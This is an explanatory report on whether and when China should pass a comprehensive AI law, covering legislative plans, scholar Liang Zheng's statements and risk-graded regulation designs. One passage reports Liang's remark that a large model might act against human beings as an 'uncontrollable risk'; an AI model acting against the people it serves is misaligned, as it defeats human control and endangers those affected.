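# Liang Zheng on a comprehensive Chinese AI law and regulation graded by risk

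## Who is Liang Zheng, and how far has China got with an AI law?

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a Chinese public policy scholar who works on AI governance. China has no single AI statute. It regulates AI through narrower rules, most of them from ministries and agencies, and since 2023 the government has discussed a national AI Law that would cover all sectors. Chinese lawyers, officials and academics disagree about when to pass such a law and how much it should add to existing rules. A related question is how to grade the law's duties so that riskier systems face stricter ones.

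Liang is a professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management in Beijing and vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also directs a research centre on AI governance and is deputy director of one on Chinese science and technology policy, according to his school's introduction to CGTN's *梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), an interview he gave to the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster. All four are academic posts, and none carries a role in drafting legislation. In the interview he argued that regulation helps the AI industry and does not slow it, but he did not bring up a single law. (A computer-vision researcher also publishes as Liang Zheng; the two are different people.)

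### How a bill becomes law

Most Chinese bills on the economy and technology start in a ministry under the State Council, the country's cabinet, though committees of the legislature can also lead the drafting. Under the legislative plan for 2025 from the State Council's General Office, 国务院办公厅 (2025), the drafting ministry gathers opinions and sends its text to the Ministry of Justice for review. If the text affects another ministry's duties, the two must negotiate first, and if it creates licences, spending or tax breaks, the agencies in charge of those have to agree. The Ministry of Justice can send a poor text back. When ministries cannot settle a serious disagreement, the Ministry of Justice should take the matter to a higher level so that the bill does not stall.

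The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body of the national legislature. In August 2026, for example, Justice Minister He Rong presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law there on the State Council's behalf, according to 张's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) in the *People's Daily*. Bills commonly go through three readings. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists bills at each stage in that session: a healthcare security law at its third reading, a revised bankruptcy law at its second, and a law on cross-border corruption at its first. Some bills need fewer than three. The Standing Committee passed the corruption law at its next session, on 6 November, less than eleven weeks after the first reading, and President Xi Jinping promulgated it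 by presidential order, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature can therefore move fast once it has a text, and the AI Law's delays have come before that stage.

A law made in this way outranks State Council regulations, which outrank departmental rules, the binding rules that ministries and agencies issue. A departmental rule may not add duties for citizens or companies unless a law or a State Council regulation provides a basis for them, so China's AI rules rely heavily on its Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Technical standards supply the detail. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, like the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content, and those with GB/T are voluntary, like the 2025 standard on basic security for generative AI services.

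### The rules now in force

| Rule | Date | One duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Issued 2021, in force March 2022 | Providers must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal profile |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (software that generates or alters text, voices, faces and images) | In force January 2023 | Providers must mark machine-generated pictures, videos and other content |
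| Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Providers must label synthetic content, including in the file's metadata |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Added 28 October 2025 | The state is to improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring |

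Only the last of these has the rank of a law, and it places no new obligation on any AI developer. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, pointed this out when the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law. The article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Concordia AI took it as a sign that Beijing preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law. That was a reasonable inference in late 2025, but the official plans of 2026 have made it less certain.

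The rules that bind companies on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are departmental rules, as Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, noted in a July 2026 interview in the *Legal Daily* (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. He wanted the state to raise some of their content, including algorithm filing and security assessment, to a higher legal rank when the time is right, to give it more authority.

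Another weakness is that responsibility is scattered. In the overview *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, the Beijing lawyer Ding (2025) named eight government bodies that can oversee generative AI services under the 2023 measures, including the cyberspace administration, the police, and the authorities for education and for radio and television. Each has an interest in how a general AI law would affect its powers. Under the State Council's procedure, the drafter would have to negotiate with every body whose duties the law touched, and that alone could take a long time.

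A law for one sector needs agreement from fewer ministries than a comprehensive one. Ding complained in December 2025 that China's traffic law assumed a human driver and so gave fully self-driving cars no legal basis. Eight months later, He Rong presented a revision with a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

### The yearly plans, 2023 to 2026

Each spring the State Council publishes a list of the bills it plans to send to the legislature and the regulations it plans to issue. The legislature's Standing Committee has its own plan. Its chairpersons approve a first version in December and the final one in April, according to an explanation of the 2024 plan by NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature. AI has appeared in these documents every year since 2023, but under different names and with varying degrees of commitment.

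The State Council (国务院) included an AI Law in its 2023 legislative work plan, which was released on 6 June 2023 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. The plan's annex divided bills into two groups. The first contained 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee, each with a ministry named as drafter. The second, longer group contained bills that it was only "preparing to submit" (预备提请). The draft AI Law (人工智能法草案) was in this second group and had no named drafter. Some press coverage went further than the plan. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, expected a draft, a review by the Standing Committee and then a vote.

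The State Council issued its next legislative plan on 9 May 2024. *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (China IP Law Update, 2024) counts 21 bills for submission. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the AI Law was again only a preparatory project. In a speech that July, Wang Hongyu, an official of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, outlined a phased approach that would begin with existing laws and "small, fast, flexible" legislation, meaning short, narrow rules passed quickly as problems appear. After the speech, Geopolitechs predicted that the AI Law was at least two or three years away.

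The State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer listed the AI Law among its 16 bills for submission or the 25 in preparation. In its place was a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, or "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". That could mean one law, several, or amendments to old ones. The government marked the published text as abridged, so the full plan may have contained more. The Standing Committee, 全国人大常委会 (2025), used the same phrase about healthy development and put AI among its preparatory projects. The bodies concerned were to press ahead with research and drafting, and the committee would arrange a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议).

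Little happened in public over the following winter. NPC delegates propose bills every year, and the legislature's committees report on what became of them. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao counted 268 such bills from the 2025 session and found no meaningful news about the AI Law in the committees' reports.

Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both institutions released their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council used stronger language than in 2025, undertaking to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "accelerate comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Comprehensive legislation (综合性立法) is the usual Chinese term for one law across all sectors, so the wording partly settles what the 2025 sentence left open, although the title "AI Law" did not return. The narrower laws also remain on the agenda,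 and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security among the areas where the cabinet wants faster work.

The Standing Committee's position on AI legislation hardly changed in 2026. Its plan for the year (全国人大常委会, 2026) schedules 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and AI is in neither group. AI is listed at the very end of the preparatory projects, as a field for legislation rather than a named law. The instruction is the same as the year before, to speed up research and drafting and to review as circumstances allow.

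### What a place in a plan is worth

A listing in the plans shows ministries where to put their effort, but it sets no binding deadline, and past listings have been only a loose guide to what happened later.

Even bills scheduled for submission or review can be delayed. The State Council planned to submit a Social Assistance Law in 2023, but two years later it was still on the list of bills to submit. Of the 23 bills that the Standing Committee scheduled for a first review in 2025, five, including the Road Traffic Safety Law revision, were scheduled for first review again in the 2026 plan. The progress of preparatory projects varies even more. The Telecommunications Law and the Consumption Tax Law were preparatory projects in 2023 and still are. But the law on Antarctic activities, a preparatory project in 2025, passed in November 2026, and an amendment to the Lawyers Law came before the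 Standing Committee in August 2026 although that year's plan listed it only as preparatory. The law firm ADVANT Nctm found that the State Council also finished several regulations in 2025 that it had listed as preparatory, such as the implementing rules for value-added tax.

A bill can move forward without being listed in a plan. In 2025 the State Council told its departments to keep studying projects outside the plan, and the Standing Committee leaves room to add whatever the Communist Party leadership decides on. The AI Law's disappearance from the 2025 list therefore did not mean it had been cancelled. The stronger wording of 2026 also does not set a deadline for the State Council to submit a bill. A draft released for public comment or a place on a legislative session's agenda would be a better sign of progress.

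### Official statements in 2026

Officials have become more definite over the year. In March the Standing Committee's annual report promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation (CGTN, 2026), and He Rong said that the government would speed up its research. At a press conference in late May, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng went slightly further, saying that the government would speed up both research on comprehensive AI legislation and work to advance it, state television reported (冀, 2026, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*).

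On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, used the old name again. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the AI Law (人工智能法) as part of balancing development and safety, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a bulletin on the technology news site 钛媒体.

At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) to set up the main pillars of a legal system for AI. It would also improve the laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The May plan did not include the word "foundational", which suggests a framework law that leaves much of the detail to other rules, although Wang did not say so explicitly. The business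 outlet Caixin (财新网) noted in its report on the press conference, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), that China still had no unified national law on AI.

Neither NDRC official, as reported, gave a date for a draft or said who is writing it. The commission may well be involved in the drafting, since it has twice promised faster work, but that is a guess. The Ministry of Justice would review a State Council draft. One of its officials, Yang Xiangbin, also called for progress on AI-related legislation at a conference in Beijing, as 陈 (2026) reported on 2 November in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*.

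By the time the Standing Committee closed its session four days later, it had adopted new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and amended 15 others in a single decision. It also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed. It did not pass an AI Law, and still had not done so by early December.

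## Does Liang Zheng want a single AI law, and when?

Liang Zheng wants binding rules for AI, and in a paper with two colleagues he called on China to legislate faster. But in four published statements from late 2023 to October 2025, he did not say whether China should pass a single AI law, or when. He may have been more specific elsewhere, such as in Chinese-language interviews, so these statements don't show that he opposes one.

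### What Liang has said

Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui come closest to addressing this question in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (2024), which they submitted to the journal *E-Government* (电子政务) in November 2023. The paper is about soft law, meaning the guidelines, voluntary standards, industry pledges and company codes that the state does not enforce. They call anything that a state body issues and can enforce "hard law".

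Zeng, Liang and Zhang argue that hard law cannot govern AI alone. Laws are slow to pass and hard to revise, while the technology changes within months. Government agencies also tend to write them with little outside participation. A law has to specify who owes which duty, which is hard when one model serves many industries and nobody can foresee all its uses. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to correct, and legislators can later adopt the parts that work.

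The authors nevertheless criticized China's existing soft law. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had set up ethics committees, but the authors found no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. In July 2023 sixteen carmakers signed an industry pledge that included a promise not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices. The carmakers' association then had to delete that clause because it conflicted with the Anti-Monopoly Law.

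Their first remedy was to give soft law better legal support, and they wrote that China needed to speed up AI legislation to do this. The Chinese term they used, 人工智能立法, can mean one statute or a whole body of rules. The only instrument they named there was a set of ministerial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which is not a statute. They noted that China had no dedicated AI law and cited another scholar's proposal for "foundational" AI legislation without endorsing or rejecting it. They did not mention the draft AI Law, although the State Council had put it in its yearly plan five months before they submitted the paper.

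Liang and his two co-authors wanted soft law to become hard law "when conditions are ripe" (条件成熟时) and expected soft law to keep its central role for some time. That suggests they wanted faster but still gradual legislation. Liang is listed second, and we can't tell how much of the wording is his.

The paper's premise that China relied mainly on soft law is doubtful, because by the paper's own definition China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are hard law. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, analysed policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that hard regulation dominated and softer constraints were weak. They too recommended combining the two, as did Qiu Jing in *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026). If Liu and Yang are right, China already has plenty of binding rules but lacks rules of higher legal rank.

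In a CGTN interview published on 4 March 2024 (Guo, 2024), Liang responded to companies' complaints that rules would slow them down further. He said that an industry without a "red line" runs a greater risk. He also said that science cannot yet explain the new abilities that emerge in large models, and that such a model might act against human beings, which he called an "uncontrollable risk". He compared the problem to telling a monkey what to do. Since you cannot communicate with it, he said, you can only put it in a zoo or impose restrictions.

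Compulsory restrictions require more than voluntary codes, but they don't require a national statute. A departmental rule or a mandatory standard could also impose them. Liang spoke of "regulations or standards" and did not say which he preferred.

In February 2025, Liang wrote in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, an opinion article for the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, that existing governance structures "can no longer keep pace" with AI, and warned that the consequences could be catastrophic without new frameworks. He was writing about international governance, not calling for a new Chinese law. He complained that Western countries shut others out of the discussion, that poorer countries lack infrastructure and talent, and that governments compete to set the standards. He called China's own legal framework "robust" and presented its "flexible governance model" as something other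 countries could learn from.

The last of the four statements, from October 2025, is also about international governance. In CGTN's *Expert: China's GGI key to building inclusive AI governance*, Liang praised the Global Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and did not discuss domestic law.

Liang sounded more satisfied with Chinese law in his 2025 *China Daily* article than in the earlier paper, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He and his co-authors wrote the paper for Chinese specialists in public administration. The article was for foreign readers of a state newspaper, so he had less reason to dwell on gaps in Chinese law.

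### The case for waiting

Other Chinese officials and scholars have been more direct about timing. Zhou Guangquan, vice chairperson of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in Beijing that the legislature accepted the need to regulate AI but did not consider a comprehensive law urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou is also dean of Tsinghua's law school. Liang works in a different school of the university, and there is no sign that he shares Zhou's view. Zhou spoke a year before the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, so his remark may no longer describe the government's position, though it still fits the Standing Committee's plan for 2026.

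Competition with the United States was one reason for the caution, according to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). Industry leaders pointed to American restrictions on advanced chips and argued that development should come before regulation. They also thought existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, together with the narrower AI rules, were enough for oversight. Wang Hongyu, whose office was organising research for a possible AI law, similarly suggested handling some disputes, such as those over copyrighted works in training data, under existing law or through judicial interpretations, the Supreme People's Court's guidance on how to apply statutes. In April 2026 Wang set out new priorities in a journal article but kept much of his earlier thinking, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount*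 (2026).

Zhi Zhenfeng made a fuller case for waiting in his *Legal Daily* interview of July 2026. He wanted China to legislate field by field first and to pass a unified AI law once conditions allowed. He said short, narrow rules had dealt well with practical problems. He also argued that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as a list of vague principles, and that drafters would in time gain experience from court cases and local legislation.

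Zhi named three conditions for a general law. Legislators need to understand how AI develops. They need to know how industries use it, since this determines whom the law should regulate and how strictly. They also need a firm grasp of how current rules and supervision work. The third condition is the easiest to meet, because regulators have applied the generative AI measures for more than three years. The first may never be fully met, since the technology keeps changing. Zhi offered no test for any of them, so a cautious legislature could always say it was too early for a law.

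Yao Xu of Fudan University had argued for "moving fast in small steps" two months earlier, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao thinks the broader implications of something new become visible only after, say, ten years, which would mean 2032 if counted from the release of ChatGPT. Yao meant the figure as an illustration, but a legislature that wanted to understand the effects first might wait that long.

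Some objections concern the general approach more than its timing. The economist Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理*, argued that regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the organisations involved, and that centralised rules take too long to form. Jiang preferred a network of communities that agree on common rules and use technical means to build trust. Waiting would not remove this objection, because regulators would still know less than companies. But Jiang considered state power indispensable against AI behaviour that causes serious harm, which leaves room for a statute of limited scope.

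*中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticised calls for early, strict and all-embracing regulation for a different reason. It argued that they treat many separate risks as if all would arrive together, and ignore differences between stages of the technology, between systems and between uses. This is a fair criticism of a law built around a long list of dangers, but a weaker one of a law about, for example, who pays for damage.

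### The case for acting now

Most legal academics seem to want faster legislation. The journal editors who introduced Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) called this the mainstream view, though their sample was not neutral because they had invited scholars who had drafted versions of the law. The editors also acknowledged considerable disagreement about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Wang Hongyu had cited the need for more consensus as a reason to go slowly.

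Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called in September 2026 for China to speed up work on a "Basic AI Law" (人工智能基本法). His main reason was the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. 陈 (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* that Li described AI as a system that now acts on the real world as well as processing information. This creates difficulties for property rights, market transactions, platform liability and how courts establish facts. He wanted rules on an agent's identity, its authority, the records it keeps and how people control it.

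A narrow regulation on agents could set up a national system of agent identities and require every developer to keep logs, without waiting for a general law. Courts cannot do either. Supporters of waiting can argue that courts are able to deal with liability under existing law, and the Supreme People's Court has issued guidelines on AI, which China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) discussed in September. Courts can decide who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase, but they mostly act after someone has suffered a loss.

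The low rank of current rules, which troubles even Zhi, is another argument for legislation. The State Council could raise their rank by issuing its own regulations, and the legislature could raise it by amending existing laws. But the AI article the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 was too weak to do so.

Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argued for a dedicated AI law because the present rules are scattered across different laws, leaving some matters unregulated and others under several regulators. Wang works at the same law institute as Zhi, so opinion is divided even there. Wang proposed a law with one central purpose, building public trust, and more detailed rules on algorithms, data, responsible parties and governance that follow from it.

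A shared purpose would not settle which regulator is in charge. MLex noted in 2024 that the agencies responsible for the internet, industry, technology and security often have different agendas. A bill that removed the overlaps between their responsibilities would take powers from some of them, making agreement harder. A weak bill could pass more easily, but it might add to the rules companies already face.

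The two sides are closer on substance than their slogans suggest. Over the next three to five years, Zhi wants China to settle how training data can lawfully be used, give key procedures a higher legal rank, and divide liability between developers, providers and users. Li and Wang would put much of this into one statute. The argument for a single statute is strongest on liability, because the same question comes up in medicine, finance and transport, and separate rules for each field could produce different answers.

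### Local rules as a trial

Zhi's plan relies partly on local governments to try out rules before the national legislature adopts them. Several are already writing AI legislation. In September, 陈 (2026) reported in *构建人工智能发展制度框架* that Guangdong province was inviting public comments on a draft regulation. The following month, *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026) described local AI legislation as a useful attempt to deal with pressing problems and as early exploration for more forward-looking safety rules.

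There is some precedent for this. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI progressed from local pilot projects to national standards. The revision of the traffic law has since gone a step further by including self-driving cars in a national bill.

Self-driving cars may be an unusually easy case, since a city can limit a trial to certain roads and vehicles, while a general-purpose model is available across the country at once. Local legislatures also lack the power to test some of the most important provisions. Under China's Legislation Law, only national laws may establish the basic civil system, define crimes or set rules for litigation. A province can fund computing centres, coordinate its departments or test a review procedure, but it cannot write a new general rule on who is liable for an AI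 agent's mistakes.

### How a general law could relate to sector rules

A general law could replace the sector rules, stand above them as a framework, or fill the gaps between them. Much of the disagreement about timing depends on which kind of law people have in mind, because a short framework needs less preparation than a full code.

Full replacement would mean moving the duties in today's departmental rules into one statute and repealing the originals. Companies would have a single text to follow, but the legislature would have to amend it whenever the technology made a detail obsolete. None of the people discussed here has proposed replacing everything. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises narrower laws alongside comprehensive legislation, which also makes full replacement unlikely. Some rules may still be replaced. According to a China Daily article of April 2026, the word "interim"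 in the title of the generative AI measures leaves room for a more comprehensive law later.

A framework law would set common principles, divide responsibility between regulators, and leave the detail to sector rules. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) proposed such a structure in *人工智能立法*, with general provisions for all AI followed by specific ones. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, said in the same *Legal Daily* interview as Zhi that the law should concentrate on a top-level framework with two parts. One would direct the industry's attention to key social values and interests, and the other would set out who decides what and by which procedure. The second part would directly address the overlap between regulators. Without it, a framework could easily become the collection of vague principles that Zhi fears.

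A gap-filling law would cover only issues that current rules don't settle, such as liability or the ownership of training data. It would probably be the quickest to draft, and it would leave the existing rules and their overlaps unchanged.

An AI Law would override conflicting departmental rules, but not necessarily other national laws. When two laws from the same body conflict, the special provision normally prevails over the general one, and the new over the old. If a new general provision contradicts an old special one and it is unclear which applies, the Standing Committee decides. A new AI Law could therefore make it unclear, for example, whether older provisions on automated decisions in the Personal Information Protection Law still apply, unless the drafters stated which law should prevail.

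Liang, Zeng and Zhang considered hard law too rigid to work alone, so their paper fits a framework or gap-filling law better than full replacement. They also wanted legislation to refer to national standards for definitions and technical measures. As an example of a mismatch, they cited a 2021 rule on car data that counted heart rhythm as biometric information, although the national standards did not. Under their approach, laws would set the basic duties and standards would supply the detail, which is close to what supporters of a framework law propose. But several statutes could refer to standards in the same way, and they did not choose between one law and several.

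## How would regulation graded by risk work, and what does Liang say about it?

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems, and Chinese scholars have included versions of this approach in their drafts of an AI law. Liang has praised flexible regulation in interviews, but in them he did not propose his own risk tiers or judge the EU's.

### From sorting to duties

The Chinese term, 分类分级, combines classification and tiering. Classification (分类) sorts systems by where people use them, what task they perform, and how much they do without supervision. Tiering (分级) then ranks them by how likely they are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A film recommender and a car's braking system may use similar techniques, but the braking system would rank higher because its mistakes can kill someone.

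The regulator then attaches duties to each grade. The lowest grade may require only a notice that the user is dealing with a machine. Higher grades require testing, record-keeping and registration, and systems in the highest grade need a permit or are banned. Finally, the regulator revises the grades, because a system can gain new abilities, many more users, or a use nobody foresaw when it was first graded.

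In a commentary for the Hunan news site Rednet, Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) propose grading AI systems by their use, their level of intelligence and how widely people use them. They want stricter procedures where AI affects data security, finance or "ideological security", and looser ones where the technology is mature and its risks are contained. The EU's tiers mainly protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so China could copy the EU's method exactly and still put different systems in the top tier.

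The legal argument for grading comes from proportionality, the principle that a state measure must help achieve its aim, restrict people no more than the aim requires, and have benefits that outweigh its burdens. A permit for every chatbot would fail the second test if a lighter rule worked as well. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* ("Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle") applies this principle to a Chinese AI law. Duties and legal liability would rise with the grade, and companies could test new products in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with temporary exemptions. The paper describes China's thinking on grading as still taking shape, without detailed rules.

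Official texts endorse the idea but give little of that detail. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for a system to test and assess risk levels. Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong (2026) quote that passage in their proposal for grading AI in schools. Fu, Chang and Su point out that the 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, require classified and tiered supervision. The 2023 measures on generative AI have a similar provision.

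In practice, the clearest threshold in the generative AI measures is whether a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people. That test covers a popular chatbot but does not identify a hospital program that might overlook a tumour.

### The EU's tiers

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. A compliance study for Chinese companies by East China University of Political Science and Law (2026) describes the Act's four risk levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with specific transparency risks, and minimal-risk applications. Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many uses.

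Chinese scholars do not all define the levels in the same way. *人工智能监管的路径选择*, a paper on the Act's lessons for China, also lists four, but they are prohibited systems, high-risk systems, other systems and general-purpose models. The last category is based on the range of things a model can do rather than on how dangerous it is, and some general-purpose models are much more dangerous than others.

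The EU has also found its duties for high-risk AI systems hard to put into practice. In June 2026 it adopted an amendment postponing them for two classes of system. The university's study warns companies that technical standards are running late while enforcement is getting stricter.

### The Chinese designs

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, produced a Model Law in August 2023 and has revised it since. Article 23 of the first version, translated by Concordia AI and published by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), sets only two grades. Products and services on a "negative list" would need a permit, and all others would need only a filing with the regulator. A new National AI Office would govern AI, and the regulator would write the list and update it periodically. It would weigh a system's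 importance to the economy and society against the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally used it.

Under Article 24 a developer needs the permit before starting research as well as before selling a product, so a laboratory would have to predict whether its work will end up on the list. Article 25 requires the applicant to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. The applicant must also have specialist staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans. The regulator has ten working days for a preliminary check and 45 days from accepting the application to decide, with a possible extension of ten days.

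Under Article 29, each permit covers a stated period and scope, and the holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. The article sets no threshold for how large a change must be to require a new application, which matters a great deal for software that changes every few weeks.

Some duties apply whether or not a product is on the list. Developers and providers must test for security before release, keep records to trace the cause of an accident, and fix defects when they find them. If a product has a large impact on someone's rights, Article 36 lets users demand an explanation of how the product reaches decisions.

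The Scholars' Draft of March 2024 (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*) reserves its strictest treatment for "critical AI", but many of the protections it proposes do not depend on a system's grade. Article 33 requires every provider to tell users what its product does and what its limits and risks are. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess safety risks and set up human supervision.

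Article 35 uses a different kind of threshold, the effect on a particular person. Anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can ask for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have it made again with human participation. This protection doesn't depend on a regulator having put the product in the right tier. Its weakness is that the person has to know AI was involved and then complain.

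Zhejiang University's law school and three other institutes published a third draft in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin that it protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. The CASS permit is a pre-launch procedure, so the Zhejiang drafters probably want lighter entry requirements than CASS proposed in 2023.

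### The draft national standard

The most detailed grading method is in a draft standard, not a draft law. The secretariat of TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the draft, which covers classifying and grading AI applications, on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, explained how the method works.

A developer or operator first classifies the application in three ways:

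- by setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- by task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
- by how capable and autonomous the system is.

An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, ethics, and knock-on risks such as effects on people's thinking. The developer or operator judges how likely the risks are and how severe their effects would be, then assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major.

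The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade. This stops a company from offsetting a serious danger in one area with low risks in others, but it could also push many applications into the upper levels. For illustration, if an application had a 10% chance of reaching "major" in each of the five areas, and these chances were independent, its chance of reaching "major" in at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If many applications reach the upper levels, the grades no longer help the regulator decide where to look first.

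The draft covers sorting, grading and later reassessment, but leaves other rules to set the duties for each level. Standards of this type are usually voluntary, although regulators often use them as a benchmark when checking compliance with binding laws. China Briefing expects state-owned companies to ask for conformity in their tenders before the law requires it. TC260 has also begun looking for participants to draft separate documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, which could set more specific requirements. China Briefing gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, fourteen months after publication, but the year may be a misprint for 2026.

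### An illustration: a hospital's diagnostic model

A hypothetical Chinese company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. A radiologist checks every scan before the patient gets a result. The grades below are estimates.

| Scheme | Where the software would fall | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | High risk, if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval | Risk management, technical records, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
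| CASS Model Law, if on the negative list | Permit group | A permit before research begins, and a new one if the risk changes |
| CASS Model Law, if not on the list | Filing group | A filing, plus the general duties on testing, tracing faults and reporting incidents |
| Scholars' Draft | Possibly "critical AI" | Disclosure of limits and risks, human supervision, and an explanation for patients whose rights it may significantly affect; stricter duties if it is critical |
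| Draft national standard | Healthcare, decision support, probably one of the upper levels | No legal duty from the grade alone, but hospitals might ask for it when buying |

The outcome under the Model Law is the hardest to predict. Its test for the negative list is based on what would happen if someone attacked or misused the system, but the hospital's main worry is that the software will miss a tumour while working normally. A regulator who read the test narrowly might leave the software off the list, while one who gave more weight to the software's importance to society might include it.

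Medical regulators already have rules for such products. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a mid-2024 draft report from Liang's institute and Alibaba, lists guidelines for registering AI medical devices, rules for managing AI-assisted diagnosis and indicators of its clinical quality. A permit from a National AI Office would be a second approval for the same software, unless the law let one approval count for both. Companies complained about this kind of duplication before the Zhejiang draft.

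Now suppose the hospital runs short of radiologists and lets the software clear healthy-looking scans without a human check. Under the Scholars' Draft, if this might significantly affect a patient's rights, the patient would gain the right to reject the result and have a doctor take part in a new one. Under the Model Law, the company would need a new permit if the software was on the list and the change altered its risk. The draft standard would call for a new grade because the software was now acting more autonomously. The code might be unchanged, so grading the software only at launch would miss the change in how it is used.

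### Where grading can go wrong

Zhou Guangquan, the senior legislator who did not consider a comprehensive law urgent, was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach. The EU's experience partly supports his caution. *人工智能监管的路径选择* lists problems with setting standards, higher costs for companies and expensive implementation, and the 2026 postponement came later. But these problems come mostly from the duties the EU attached to its high-risk tier. China could grade systems by risk and attach fewer duties, or delay the duties until the standards were ready.

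Xu Wei and Zhang Limei want to borrow selectively from the EU. They consider China's current regulation too rigid and would adjust the controls to each setting. They would also set clear minimum safety requirements so that security concerns do not spread to everything. This approach would suit the hospital, where the same software needs different controls depending on whether a doctor checks its work. However, it would give officials more discretion and make companies less certain of what they must do.

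A bad choice of indicators is harder to correct, because every later step depends on the grade. The Model Law's focus on attack and misuse is one example of a bad choice. Companies may also game the grades. China Briefing advises them to design their products and human oversight around a target tier, since changing a product after launch costs more. Patients benefit if a company keeps a radiologist in the loop to get a lower grade, but not if it only describes an autonomous product as "decision support". Under the draft standard, developers and operators do their own grading, so someone else should check the grade, at least at the upper levels.

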